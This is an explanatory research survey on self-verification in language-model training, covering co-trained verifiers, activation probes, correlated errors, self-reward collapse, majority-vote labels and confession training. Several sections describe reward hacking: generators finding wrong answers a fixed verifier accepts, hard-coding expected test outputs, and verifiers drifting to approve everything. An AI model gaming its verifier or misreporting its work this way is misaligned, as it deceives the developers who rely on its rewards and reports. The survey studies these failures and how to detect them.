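*RL Tango* also reports that its generator needed only 60 updates to match 200 updates of ordinary GRPO, a 3.3-fold gain in efficiency. However, those 60 updates required 20 verifier updates and the 40 at the start, for a total of 120. The verifier also had to check the solutions in every generator update, so the saving in computation is much smaller than 3.3-fold.

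A smaller experiment used two 1.5-billion-parameter models, a generator and a verifier, and tested freezing one while training the other. The task was to join the last letters of a list of words, which allows a program to label every step. With the generator frozen, the verifier soon stopped improving. With the verifier frozen, the generator made no progress for 20 updates, and the verifier's poor step judgments left it worse than a generator trained without any verifier.

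These results support training the verifier online, but they don't show whether two networks are better than one. Testing this would take a run with the same step rewards and a single shared network.

### Gnosis, a probe on the generator's internal states

Ghasemabadi and Niu developed Gnosis, a verifier that falls between the two designs. It is a probe, a small network that reads the internal states of a larger one, and has about 5 million parameters. While a frozen generator writes a solution, Gnosis reads the generator's last-layer activations and its attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. It compresses both to a fixed size and outputs the probability that the solution is correct.

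The probe's weights are separate from the generator's, so training the probe can't change the generator. But all the probe's information about a solution comes from the generator's processing. The probe's training data are also in-distribution, because they are the generator's own answers to about 14,000 mathematics problems and 40,000 trivia questions, labelled with answer keys. For a generator with 20 billion parameters, collecting the data and training the probe took about 12 hours on two GPUs and cost about $25.

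Ghasemabadi and Niu measured how often a verifier scores a random correct solution above a random incorrect one. On Qwen3 1.7B's solutions to competition mathematics problems, the verifier Gnosis did so 95% of the time, compared with 90% for the better of two reward models with 8 billion parameters. Gnosis took 25 milliseconds per solution regardless of length, although extracting the attention maps from a long solution may add overhead.

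Gnosis did not win every comparison. On mathematics answers from the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss, it reached 85%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 92%. The comparison with the reward models also favours Gnosis, because it had trained on labelled answers from each generator and they had not. Comparing Gnosis with a large verifier trained on the same answers would better test whether internal states contain information that the text lacks.

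If the generator kept training, its internal states would change and the probe could become less accurate. Some evidence suggests that a probe can still work after moderate changes. A probe trained on the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 93% on the mathematics solutions of a related 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 96% for that model's own probe. Probes transferred less well between models with different styles, such as one that reasons at length and one that answers directly.

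A probe might catch a mistake that the generator would approve if prompted to check it, because the generator's internal states can contain signs of the mistake that don't affect its verdict. A probe is less likely to help when the generator is consistently wrong about something, because its internal states may then look the same as when it is right.

### Does a model miss its own mistakes?

Suppose a model misreads Tim's problem and takes the bundle to cost 10 dollars before the discount. If it rereads the problem to check its solution, it may well make the same mistake, get 8 dollars again and approve the answer. A model that tends to make different mistakes is more likely to catch the word "each".

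*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan et al., 2025) looked for this effect in 37 models and nine sets of tasks. It measured verifier gain, the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the share of all solutions that are correct. This predicts how much a solver would improve by trying again until the verifier accepts. Gains were smallest when models judged their own solutions, larger for solutions from other models in the same family, and largest for solutions from other families. Verifiers also accepted more wrong solutions when the solver's writing resembled their own.

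Reasoning training widened the difference. Qwen models that had gone through it accepted more of their own wrong solutions and gained less from checking themselves, but they became better at checking solutions from other model families. Lu and colleagues advise against using strong reasoning models as their own verifiers.

The small gains may have causes other than a blind spot. Qwen3 models showed signs of checking their work in 96% of their solutions, against 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, so there may have been few errors left for another check to catch. The solver's accuracy also limits the possible gain, because a solver that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points, while one that is right 40% of the time can gain up to 60. This limit is tighter for strong models judging themselves than for the cross-family average, which includes weak solvers.

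A similar problem affects research on self-preference, the tendency of models to favour their own answers in comparisons. A model's wrong answers are mostly to questions it finds hard, and it may judge everyone's answers to those questions badly. To separate self-preference from bad judgement, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took comparisons that a model's own answer should have lost. They replaced that answer with another model's answer to the same question that should also have lost. If the model was just as likely to choose the replacement, authorship didn't explain its original choice.

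In one test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own worse answers an average vote of 39.1%, but subtracting its votes for the replacement answers left only 6.8 points. Across repetitions of four earlier studies, this control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. Some bias remained, including 22.9 of the original 43.5 points for Gemma 2 9B.

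A model that verifies its own solutions seems to miss mistakes mostly because it judges badly where it also solves badly, not because it favours its own writing. This is only partly reassuring for shared-weight verifiers, since the mistakes still get through. A separate verifier with the same gaps in its knowledge would miss them too, so using a second network doesn't by itself make the verifier independent.

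These two studies also did not train the models to verify, whereas co-training penalises a model for approving its own wrong solutions. Co-training can probably remove a general tendency to approve, as the large gains in PAG suggest, but it is less clear that it can remove a misunderstanding that affects both solving and checking. Lu and colleagues found larger gains on mathematics and logic puzzles than on factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

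### What correlated errors do to a second opinion

Suppose a generator is wrong on 20 of 100 problems, and a verifier misjudges 20 of the 100 solutions. The value of the verifier's approval depends on how often both err on the same problem. If their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both err is 0.2² + ρ · 0.2 · 0.8.

| Correlation | Wrong solutions approved | Correct solutions rejected | Approved solutions that are correct | Verifier gain |
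|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 | 64 of 68 (94%) | 14 points |
| 0.5 | 12 | 8 | 72 of 84 (86%) | 6 points |
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 80 of 100 (80%) | 0 points |

The verifier is 80% accurate in every row, so its accuracy is a poor measure of how far to trust its approval. Averaging many judgments from the same verifier doesn't solve the problem either, because it removes random errors but not the ones the verifier repeats because it misunderstands something.

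Models from different developers also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option well above the one-third of the time expected by chance with three wrong options. Agreement was higher for models from the same developer and for more accurate models, and it reached 97% for two closely related Llama models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

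The overlap in errors varies a lot between pairs of models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tested pairs on graduate-level science questions. Among questions that at least one model got wrong, the share on which both gave the same wrong answer ranged from 2.1% to 46.5% across four example pairs. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs that GPT-4.1 and Claude models share confident errors, but the test covered only 46 questions and the result was not statistically significant. A verifier from another developer is therefore a reasonable first choice, but measuring the overlap is better than assuming it is small. The two networks in *RL Tango* both come from the Qwen2.5 family, so they may share more errors than you would expect from their separate weights.

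### Using a shared verifier as a safety check

Developers may want to use a model's verdicts to decide whether its output is safe to act on, for example whether to run a program it has written. Approval from a verifier that shares the generator's weights is weak evidence of safety. The failures that matter most are those the generator doesn't detect, and the verifier may miss them too because it is the same network. It was also trained to assess tasks with answer keys, and its accuracy may not carry over to safety questions without them.

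Sharing weights also means that an update that damages the generator can damage the verifier, which could then approve the same fraction of outputs even as their quality falls. A separate verifier with fixed weights at least provides a stable standard of comparison.

Rejections are still useful. In the example above, half of the rejected solutions are wrong whether the correlation is 0 or 0.5, although rejections are rarer at 0.5. A developer could therefore use a shared verifier as a first filter and act on its rejections, but require another check before trusting an approval, such as tests, human review or a model from another family. The developer can measure how much the filter misses by running it on the model's own known failures and counting how many it approves.

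### How a generator exploits a fixed verifier

If a separate verifier provides the generator's reward and is never updated, the generator can gradually find wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analysed how this happens. They assume a verifier that accepts every correct solution and some wrong ones, which they call hacks. Let p be the share of solutions that the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted solutions that are hacks. The share of all solutions that are correct is then p(1 − q). Training raises p, but the reward does not limit q. If p rises from 60% to 90% while q rises from 30% to 60%, the average reward rises by half, but the share of correct solutions falls from 42% to 36%.

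Moya and colleagues also derived when q grows. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in which the weights would have to move to make correct solutions, hacks and rejected solutions more probable. Under idealised training with very small steps, q grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q · ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The left-hand term is positive if the change that favours correct solutions over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct solutions. This could happen if, for example, the model learns a format that the verifier tends to accept and that is easier to produce without working through the problem. The right-hand term is never negative and increases with q, so hacks that are already common tend to become more common.

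Moya and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, using a task that involved replacing digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test problems, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had made it easy to find a way to fool the verifier and had shown the model examples beforehand, so the experiment shows how bad the damage can get but doesn't measure how often it occurs.

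Wrong answers that the verifier accepts can't be detected from the training logs alone. If the verifier gives the same rewards, a run in which some accepted answers are wrong produces the same logs as a run in which they are all correct. Detecting the errors requires another source of information, such as a person or a better test.

Moya and colleagues added audits that reveal whether an accepted answer is correct. When an audit finds a hack, their correction pushes the model away from it, but only in ways that don't slow the rise in acceptance. Auditing all accepted answers raised correctness on test problems to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter of them gave 95.2%.

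Verifier errors can do much more harm when many problems share the same wrong answer. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems with a verifier that accepted exactly one wrong answer to each. They varied only how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of the rewarded answers were wrong. After it, the share fell to 2.5% when each problem had a different wrong answer. When all 64 had the same one, the share averaged 16%, with individual runs between 2% and 56%. With the sampled form of GRPO, the share fell by about 10 points when the wrong answers were different and rose by about 66 points when they were the same.

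This happens because all the problems train the same weights. When the verifier accepts a wrong answer on one problem, that answer becomes more probable on every problem, and when the verifier rejects it, it becomes less probable on every problem. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, the effect disappeared. They also compared two repairs to the verifier that removed the same number of errors. Removing the common error left the network up to 38 percentage points more accurate than removing the scattered ones, but only 8 points more accurate at a lower learning rate.

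The network had only about 100,000 parameters and the researchers had planted the errors, so the numbers won't carry over to large models. But the mechanism makes correlated errors look worse. What matters in Li and colleagues' analysis is whether the generator tends to make a mistake on the same problems where the verifier accepts it. This seems especially likely when the two are one network, which makes a shared verifier's verdicts a risky reward as well. ("When the model's own verdicts become its reward" covers always-yes collapse and the runs in *Soft-SVeRL* that used an external verifier.)

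Continuing to train a separate verifier against an answer key should make it harder to exploit. Once the generator starts to produce a wrong solution that the verifier accepts, that solution enters the verifier's training data with the label "incorrect". The answer key thus serves as an audit, as in *RL Tango*, where it also contributes directly to the generator's reward. This training can't correct errors that the key misses, such as a right answer reached through faulty reasoning. Finding those requires auditing the reasoning as well as the answer.

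## When the model's own verdicts become its reward

Many tasks have no answer key or test suite. A program can't reliably check a proof written in ordinary language or decide whether a poem is good. One option is self-reward, which uses the model's own verdicts as the reward for its solutions. In an early example, *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a model scored its own responses and was then trained, over several rounds, to prefer the ones it had scored highly.

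With an answer key, the average reward is the share of solutions that are correct. With self-reward, it is the share that the model approves, which can rise even if the solutions don't improve. If a model gets 20% of its problems right, and approves 90% of its correct solutions and 30% of its wrong ones, its average reward is 0.20 with an answer key and 0.42 with self-reward.

| | Correct solutions | Correct solutions approved | Wrong solutions approved | Average reward |
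|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 90% | 30% | 0.42 |
| After learning to solve more problems | 50% | 90% | 30% | 0.60 |
| After becoming more lenient | 20% | 90% | 52.5% | 0.60 |
| After approving everything | 20% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

The reward rises in the same way whether the model's solutions improve or its verdicts become more lenient, and it is highest when the model approves everything. If the generator and verifier share weights, training the generator can change the verdict on a particular solution. This can't happen with a separate, fixed verifier, though the generator can still find wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.

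### Rewards from a checklist

*Soft-SVeRL*, which researchers at the AI company Cohere published in May 2026, studies this problem for instructions with several requirements, such as a request for exactly three bullet points about Paris that avoid the word "travel". DeepSeek-R1 turned each instruction into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, usually five to eight, before training began. The verifier answers each question separately. A response that passes every question earns full reward, and any other response earns partial credit based on the share of questions it passes.

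Averaging several verdicts can make the reward less noisy. If each of K verdicts has variance v and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

v · (1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K

A single yes-or-no verdict has a variance of at most 0.25. Averaging six independent verdicts reduces this to 0.04, but if the verdicts have a correlation of 0.5, it reduces it only to 0.15. A model that misreads a response will probably misjudge several items at once, so self-verification may gain less from averaging than it would if the verdicts were independent. Averaging also gives partial credit to responses that fail the instruction as a whole.

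Checklists seem to help most when the verifier is weak. The researchers trained the same model with each of two external verifiers, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. With the smaller verifier, the model reached 84.2% accuracy with checklist rewards and 80.8% when the verifier judged the whole response at once. With the larger one, judging the whole response worked slightly better, at 85.6% against 85.0%.

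These percentages come from IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check exactly. The training prompts had the same kinds of requirements, but the researchers used the program to set rewards only in comparison runs. In the other runs, the model learned from its own verdicts alone, and the researchers could use the program to track how its real accuracy changed.

### Always-yes collapse

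Command R7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, scored 73.9% on IFEval at the start of training. In a run where it judged its own responses without safeguards, its accuracy fell to 55.1% in 400 steps while its measured reward rose. *Soft-SVeRL* calls this always-yes collapse and gives two causes.

One cause is correlated priors. A model tends to be most overconfident about the responses it is most likely to generate. As a verifier, the model might therefore do well on a general test set and still misjudge the responses that determine its reward.

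The other cause is gradient coupling, meaning that the same weights control both the responses and the reward. As with the verification reward in the "empty solution loop", the gradient of the average reward has two parts. One makes approved responses more probable, and the other makes the verdicts on the model's existing responses more favourable. An ordinary reinforcement learning step treats each reward as a fixed number, so it includes only the first part. It doesn't push the verdicts directly towards "yes", but they can still drift because each update to the responses also changes the verifier. *Soft-SVeRL* doesn't test how much of the collapse comes from a direct push and how much from this drift.

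Once the model approves everything, all responses earn the same reward and learning stops, which alone would leave accuracy unchanged. The 19-point fall suggests that much of the drop happened earlier, when rewards still differed between responses but no longer reflected their quality.

In a comparison run, the judge was a frozen copy of the starting model. After 200 steps, accuracy was 73.8%, almost where it began. A weak judge alone was not enough to cause the fall, which suggests that the shared weights were responsible. The comparison is imperfect because the frozen-judge run was half as long as the run with shared weights.

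### How *Soft-SVeRL* stabilises training

The full method adds four safeguards. The simplest is repeated voting. The model judges each checklist item eight times, and the item passes only if at least six of the votes (75%) are "yes".

The model also trains as a verifier on gold examples, which are responses with known labels for each item. This works like co-training with an answer key, except that the examples come from a fixed collection.

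Replay adds the model's current responses to this verifier training, with labels from the model's own votes. With eight votes, replay labels an item as satisfied if six or more are "yes", labels it as failed if three or fewer are, and leaves it out otherwise. Replay can't correct a confident mistake. If all eight votes are wrongly "yes", it trains the verifier to approve the item again, and only the gold examples can correct the error.

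The last safeguard is a penalty on "yes" votes. It applies when a response fails the checklist as a whole, and covers every item of that response with at least one "yes". The complete objective is

J(θ) = J_gen(θ) + λ_v · J_ver(θ) − λ_p · J_part(θ)

where J_gen is the reward for responses, J_ver the reward for correct verdicts on gold and replay examples, and J_part the rate of "yes" votes on the penalised items.

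The penalty has two weaknesses. If a response meets five of its six requirements, the penalty also discourages the five correct approvals. And because a response that passes every item is exempt, the penalty can slow a collapse but can't reverse a complete one, where the model already approves everything.

The researchers tested four versions for 100 steps each:

| Version | IFEval accuracy |
|---|---|
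| Before training | 73.9% |
| Gold examples, 3 votes, penalty weight 0.5 | 74.8% |
| Gold examples, 3 votes, penalty weight 0.1 | 75.6% |
| Gold examples and replay, 3 votes | 76.3% |
| Gold examples and replay, 8 votes | 77.0% |

Each change added less than 1 point, while a score near 75% on 541 prompts has a standard error of almost 2 points. Comparing models on the same prompts removes some of this noise, but the table is still weak evidence that any single safeguard helps. The total gain of 3 points is more convincing. All four versions used gold examples and a penalty, so they don't show whether either is necessary. They stopped at 100 steps, whereas the naive run lasted 400, so it is unclear whether the full method prevents collapse or only delays it.

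External verifiers did much better:

| Source of the reward | After 200 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.4% | 84.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| The exact checking program | 87.2% | 88.9% |

The best self-verifying model is 7 to 8 points behind the two external verifiers at 500 steps. That gap overstates how much sharing weights hurts performance, because the external runs had five times as many steps and the verifiers were about 3 and 17 times as large as the model. A fairer comparison would use a separate 7-billion-parameter verifier trained on the same gold examples.

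Self-verification in *Soft-SVeRL* also depends on outside information about correctness, which the model can't change by changing its verdicts. This information comes from the gold labels and DeepSeek-R1's checklists. When the researchers used checklists from the starting model instead, with gpt-oss-20b as the verifier, accuracy after 200 steps was 75.1% rather than 82.4%. A model that wrote its own checklists as well as its own verdicts would probably learn much less.

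### The consensus trap

Majority voting provides labels without gold examples or a stronger model. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), an earlier method, rewards each solution that matches the most common answer. This can work surprisingly well even when that answer is wrong. Suppose a model writes 32 solutions to a hard problem: 4 give the most common answer, which is wrong, 2 are correct, and the other 26 give various other wrong answers. Those 26 correctly earn 0, so only 6 solutions get the wrong reward.

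But training on these rewards makes the model's solutions to a problem agree more often. If 28 of the 32 solutions later give the same wrong answer and the other 4 are also wrong, 28 rewards are wrong. Pan and colleagues call this the consensus trap. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with TTRL, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to 80%, and the majority answer stayed correct on only about 70% of problems.

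Their method, CoVerRL, adds a verifier that can overrule the vote:

1. The model writes 32 solutions to a problem, and the most common answer becomes the provisional label.
2. The same model checks a sample of the solutions with that answer. Training drops the problem unless more than half of the verdicts are positive.
3. On the remaining problems, the verifier earns reward for approving solutions with the majority answer and for rejecting a solution with the least common one. It trains on equal numbers of both.
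4. When the verifier rejects a solution, the model revises it and earns reward if it reaches the provisional label.
5. GRPO updates the shared weights using 16 of the 32 solutions and all the verdicts and revisions.

On Tim's cable problem, 42 dollars wins the vote. If two of the verifier's three checks take the word "each" into account and reject 42, training drops the problem. The model is then not rewarded for answering 42, but it doesn't learn the correct answer of 34 from this problem either. If the verifier misses the mistake, it is rewarded for approving 42.

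A verifier trained on majority answers can learn to reject them because it reads only one solution at a time and doesn't see the votes. It can't copy the majority, so it has to look for signs of correctness in the solution's reasoning. If the majority is right on most problems, checking each calculation will usually earn more reward than any habit that fits only the wrong labels. The verifier's own reasoning also seems to matter. When Pan and colleagues removed its extended reasoning, its replies shrank to one-line verdicts within 100 steps, and its accuracy was much lower.

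During training, the share of wrong majority answers that the verifier rejected rose from about 22% to almost 50%, while it rejected only about 5% of the correct ones. If the majority answer is right on 70% of problems, this filtering raises the accuracy of the remaining labels to 82%. Pan and colleagues report almost 88%, which would require the majority answer to be right on about 79% of problems before filtering, so the generator's majority answers seem to have improved too.

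The next table gives average accuracy in percent on three mathematics benchmarks and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Before training | TTRL | CoVerRL, first attempt | CoVerRL, after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 27.4 | 33.1 | 36.9 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.8 | 30.0 | 33.2 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7 | 41.1 | 43.8 | 45.8 |

The paper's headline gains of 4.7 to 5.9 points over TTRL are for answers after revision. On first attempts, the gains are 2.7 to 3.8 points. For the largest model, voting alone accounts for most of the improvement.

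The results for verification are mixed. After training, Qwen2.5-7B judged 86.5% of its MATH500 solutions correctly, up from 54.0% and above the roughly 77% it would have scored by approving everything. On AIME 2024, it judged 58.8% correctly, below the roughly 85% it would have scored by rejecting everything. There is some evidence that the ability to verify transfers to solutions from other sources. On the mathematics part of RewardBench, a test of reward models, the Llama model's score rose from 58.6 to 70.0, slightly above GPT-4 Turbo's.

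Training the verifier was important. When Pan and colleagues left it out of the updates for the smallest model, first-attempt accuracy on MATH500 fell from 69.0% to 64.6%, and revision stopped helping. Removing only the filter lowered accuracy by about 2 points.

Pan and colleagues also tried combining majority labels with PAG, the method by Jiang and colleagues that lets a model revise rejected solutions. The verifier collapsed in the opposite direction and rejected everything, and accuracy after revision fell from about 45% to almost zero. They think the training data was imbalanced because the wrong answers were much more varied than the majority answers. CoVerRL balances the two kinds of example, but it also uses GRPO instead of PPO, so the comparison doesn't show which change prevented the collapse.

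CoVerRL relies on problems with one definite answer and a starting model whose majority answer is usually right, rather than on human labels. These majority answers are a weaker anchor than a fixed set of gold labels because they change as the model trains.

### Expert grades for proofs

Majority voting doesn't work for proofs, since two valid proofs of the same theorem may have little in common. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) started with human grades instead. Mathematicians scored model-written proofs as 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. A verifier then learned to list the problems in a proof and predict its score.

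A verifier trained this way could still give a flawed proof the right score but justify it by citing an error that doesn't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier, also using examples graded by experts, to judge whether the reported problems are real and justify the score. They then made the verifier's reward the product of three numbers, one for following the format, one for predicting the right score and one for passing the meta-verifier's check. The meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores were no less accurate.

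The generator needed separate training to judge itself. When it had to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. Shao and colleagues gave the whole response the reward

R = 0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m

provided that it followed the format. Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the generator's own score, and m is the meta-verification score for the generator's analysis. The table assumes that m is 1 whenever the generator's score is right.

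| Proof, according to the verifier | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 |
| Complete | 0 | 0.76 |
| Minor errors | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Fatal flaw | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatal flaw | 1 | 0 |

The generator therefore gets no reward for calling a bad proof good, and a small reward for reporting the flaw. It gets the most reward if it finds and fixes the flaw before finishing.

Shao and colleagues share weights between the two roles only from one stage to the next. In each round, they train the verifier first, then start the generator as a copy of it. The next verifier starts from a model that combines both skills. While the generator trains, its reward comes from the verifier, so it can't raise that reward by becoming more lenient towards its own solutions. This removes the gradient coupling in *Soft-SVeRL*, although the generator can still exploit mistakes the verifier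 already makes.

Grading by hand became slow as the proofs improved, so the system labelled them automatically in the last two rounds. It wrote many analyses of each proof and used meta-verification to check any problems they reported. If meta-verification confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof got that score. If no analysis found a genuine problem, the proof got 1. Any other proof was discarded or sent to experts. Shao and colleagues say the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments. But if every analysis missed a mistake, the flawed proof would enter the training data with a score of 1, and more analyses by the same model may not catch the mistake.

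The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. It used a lot of computation, including 64 checks of each candidate proof. Mathematicians graded these results, so they are stronger evidence than the paper's comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the system's own verifier did the grading.

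### A critic that practises on checkable tasks

Kimi K2 is a large open-weight model from 2025. According to Kimi, the model acts as its own critic on tasks such as writing a research report, judging responses against rubrics (written grading criteria). Its current attempts at tasks with automatic checks keep the critic up to date, and those checks anchor the critic's judgments of other kinds of work.

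This gives the critic fresh examples with reliable labels, but only for tasks such as mathematics and programming. It may also become a better judge of reports, depending on how well the skill transfers. A critic could become very good at finding errors in calculations and still reward reports for sounding confident.

### Expert answers and an adversarial critic

A collection of good expert answers can also serve as an anchor. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025; not the Cai group that studied noisy rewards) introduced RARO, which gives one network two opposing tasks. The policy (the generator) answers a question. The critic sees this answer next to an expert's, without being told which is which, and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie.

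In RARO's mathematics experiments, the critic earned a reward of 1 for picking the expert's answer, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for picking the policy's answer. The policy earned 1 if the critic picked its answer and 0.6 for a tie. A critic that always picked the policy's answer would therefore earn no reward, which is how RARO keeps the critic from collapsing into approving everything.

Without the tie option, a critic facing two equally good answers would have to guess, and the policy's reward would be mostly noise. If the critic is right with probability q when it picks an answer, picking earns q on average, so it should declare a tie whenever q is below 0.55. Removing ties lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath, a collection of math problems, from 41.3% to 38.6%.

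Ties also add a way for training to fail. If the critic always declares a tie, it gets a reward of 0.55 each time and every answer gets 0.6, so the policy learns nothing. This happened when Cai and colleagues had the critic give its verdict without reasoning first, and accuracy was only 35.9%.

The policy can also exploit the critic's forgetting by dropping a trick once the critic learns to recognise it and returning to it later. RARO therefore takes half of the critic's examples from a store of all past answers. Without the store, the critic's reward swung widely after about 300 steps, the critic ended up declaring ties, and accuracy was 35.4%. Training on current answers alone was not enough here, although it works in several methods with ground-truth labels. RARO may differ because its policy earns reward for fooling the critic.

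A 7-billion-parameter model trained with RARO reached 57.5% on DeepMath. The best other method that didn't use a checking program reached 49.3%, and ordinary RLVR reached 66.2%. These results don't show that RARO can work without an answer key, because the expert answers on DeepMath were the dataset's correct answers. The critic received one of these alongside another answer and had to identify which was which.

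Poetry is closer to the intended use. The 7-billion-parameter model's poems beat the human originals in 25.0% of comparisons, against 5.9% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same poems. GPT-5 judged the comparisons, so these win rates partly reflect its preferences. The rewards also oscillated during training, which did not happen on mathematics.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) found in *Right in the Right Way* that imitating experts isn't always enough to learn correctness. They trained a separate network, the discriminator, to distinguish human bug fixes from a model's. When its verdict was the only reward, the model learned to make small edits, as human programmers do, but didn't fix more bugs. When they multiplied the verdict by the result of the unit tests, accuracy rose from 50% to 65% and the edits stayed small. Judging whether an edit works is harder than seeing its size, because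 it requires understanding the program. The discriminator also gave its score without reasoning first, which may explain part of the difference from RARO.

Damani and colleagues also showed that demonstrations can compensate for a bad automatic checker. On arithmetic puzzles with a deliberately flawed checker, a model trained with ordinary RLVR learned to exploit the flaw. Adding the discriminator raised true accuracy from 20% to 60% and almost eliminated the exploit.

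### Keeping the verdict out of the solution's reward

A model can also learn to assess its own work without being rewarded for a favourable assessment. In RL^V, RISE and V1-PairRL, an answer key or test suite makes this easy. In December 2025, OpenAI described a related method that trains models to confess and applies to behaviour more generally. After its main answer, the model writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions or took any improper shortcuts. Training rewards the report only for honesty, and the report does not affect the reward for the answer.

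Suppose a model makes a program pass its tests by writing the expected outputs into the code. Under self-reward, it gains by approving the program. If it instead writes a confession that is rewarded separately, the program's reward doesn't depend on whether the confession approves the program or admits the cheating. The generator in DeepSeekMath-V2 has a similar incentive to admit flaws, but one total reward covers both its proof and its assessment, so the assessment text also gets credit for the quality of the proof.

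Confession training still needs a judge to decide whether the model's report is honest. If the judge misses a shortcut, the model can earn full reward for a report that leaves it out. The method also doesn't provide a reward for the main answer, so on tasks without an answer key, developers need another way to decide which answers are good.

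## Do solving and verifying improve together?

The last premise of the argument for co-training is that solving and verifying both improve when one run trains both. Researchers use this idea to support three different claims:

- Both scores rise during training.
- With the same amount of computation, a co-trained model solves better than a model trained only to solve, and verifies better than a model trained only to verify.
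- Progress on one task causes progress on the other, which researchers call transfer.

It is easiest to show that both scores rise, but the same would be true of two separate networks, each trained on one task. Transfer, where training on one task improves the other, is a reason to share weights, but the improvement may be too small to justify the training time. If an hour of verification training adds 1 point to solving accuracy and an hour of solving practice adds 3, a developer who only wants solutions would do better to spend the hour on solving.

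That developer needs the comparison at equal compute. If a co-trained model solves problems better despite having practised solving less, verification training must have helped. It may have taught the model to check its work, or it may have helped in another way, such as by keeping solutions from growing too long.

### Verification accuracy can rise on its own

Papers often measure verification by how many of its own solutions a model judges correctly. As the RISE results showed, a verifier can score well on this measure by rejecting everything. The score can also change when only the generator has changed. Let p be the share of solutions that are correct, a the share of correct solutions that the verifier approves, and r the share of wrong solutions that it rejects. Then

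accuracy = p · a + (1 − p) · r

The table shows what happens to the results of three unchanged verifiers when the generator goes from solving 5% of problems to 50%.

| Verifier | Correct solutions approved | Wrong solutions rejected | Accuracy at 5% solved | Accuracy at 50% solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "wrong" | 0% | 100% | 95% | 50% |
| Lenient | 90% | 60% | 61.5% | 75% |
| Strict | 60% | 90% | 88.5% | 75% |

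The solving and verifying scores both rise with the lenient verifier, even though it has learned nothing. With the strict verifier, solving seems to improve while verifying gets worse.

Balanced accuracy, (a + r) / 2, avoids this problem. It is 50% for any verifier that always gives the same answer, and 75% for both the lenient and the strict verifier at either pass rate. Testing the verifier on the same stored solutions before and after training also works, because p then stays fixed. But testing whether the verifier can detect the generator's new mistakes requires a balanced sample of current solutions.

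### Training a model only to verify

The most direct test of transfer is to train a model on one task and measure its performance on the other. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* does this in both directions with Qwen2.5-Instruct models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each run lasts 1,000 steps of GRPO on about 17,000 math problems, with 128 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt.

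In the solving-only runs, the responses are solutions. In the verification-only runs, the model still writes solutions at every step, but only its verdicts on them earn reward. The method discards malformed and overlong solutions, as well as problems on which every solution was wrong. From the rest it picks equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, spread over many problems, and the model writes eight verdicts on each.

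The verification-only models turned out to solve problems about as well as the solving-only ones. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, in percent and averaged over 16 attempts per problem:

| Benchmark | Trained only to solve | Trained only to verify |
|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Minerva | 25.3 | 25.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 37.8 | 39.8 |
| MATH500 | 70.9 | 74.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 16.3 | 19.4 |
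| AIME 2025 | 18.1 | 11.7 |
| Average | 38.9 | 38.4 |
| Tokens per solution | 4,458 | 1,152 |

The verification-only model used about a quarter of the tokens. It scored 6.4 points lower on AIME 2025, which is only about two of the benchmark's 30 problems. The smaller verification-only models scored higher on average, by 1.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters and by 1 point at 3 billion.

It is tempting to conclude that learning to check taught these models to solve. But this comparison leaves out the models' scores before training, and two models can also match because neither has improved. Alibaba's technical report on Qwen2.5 (2024) gives the starting models' accuracy on the full MATH test set, from which the 500 problems of MATH500 come:

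| | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training, full MATH test set | 55.2 | 65.9 | 75.5 |
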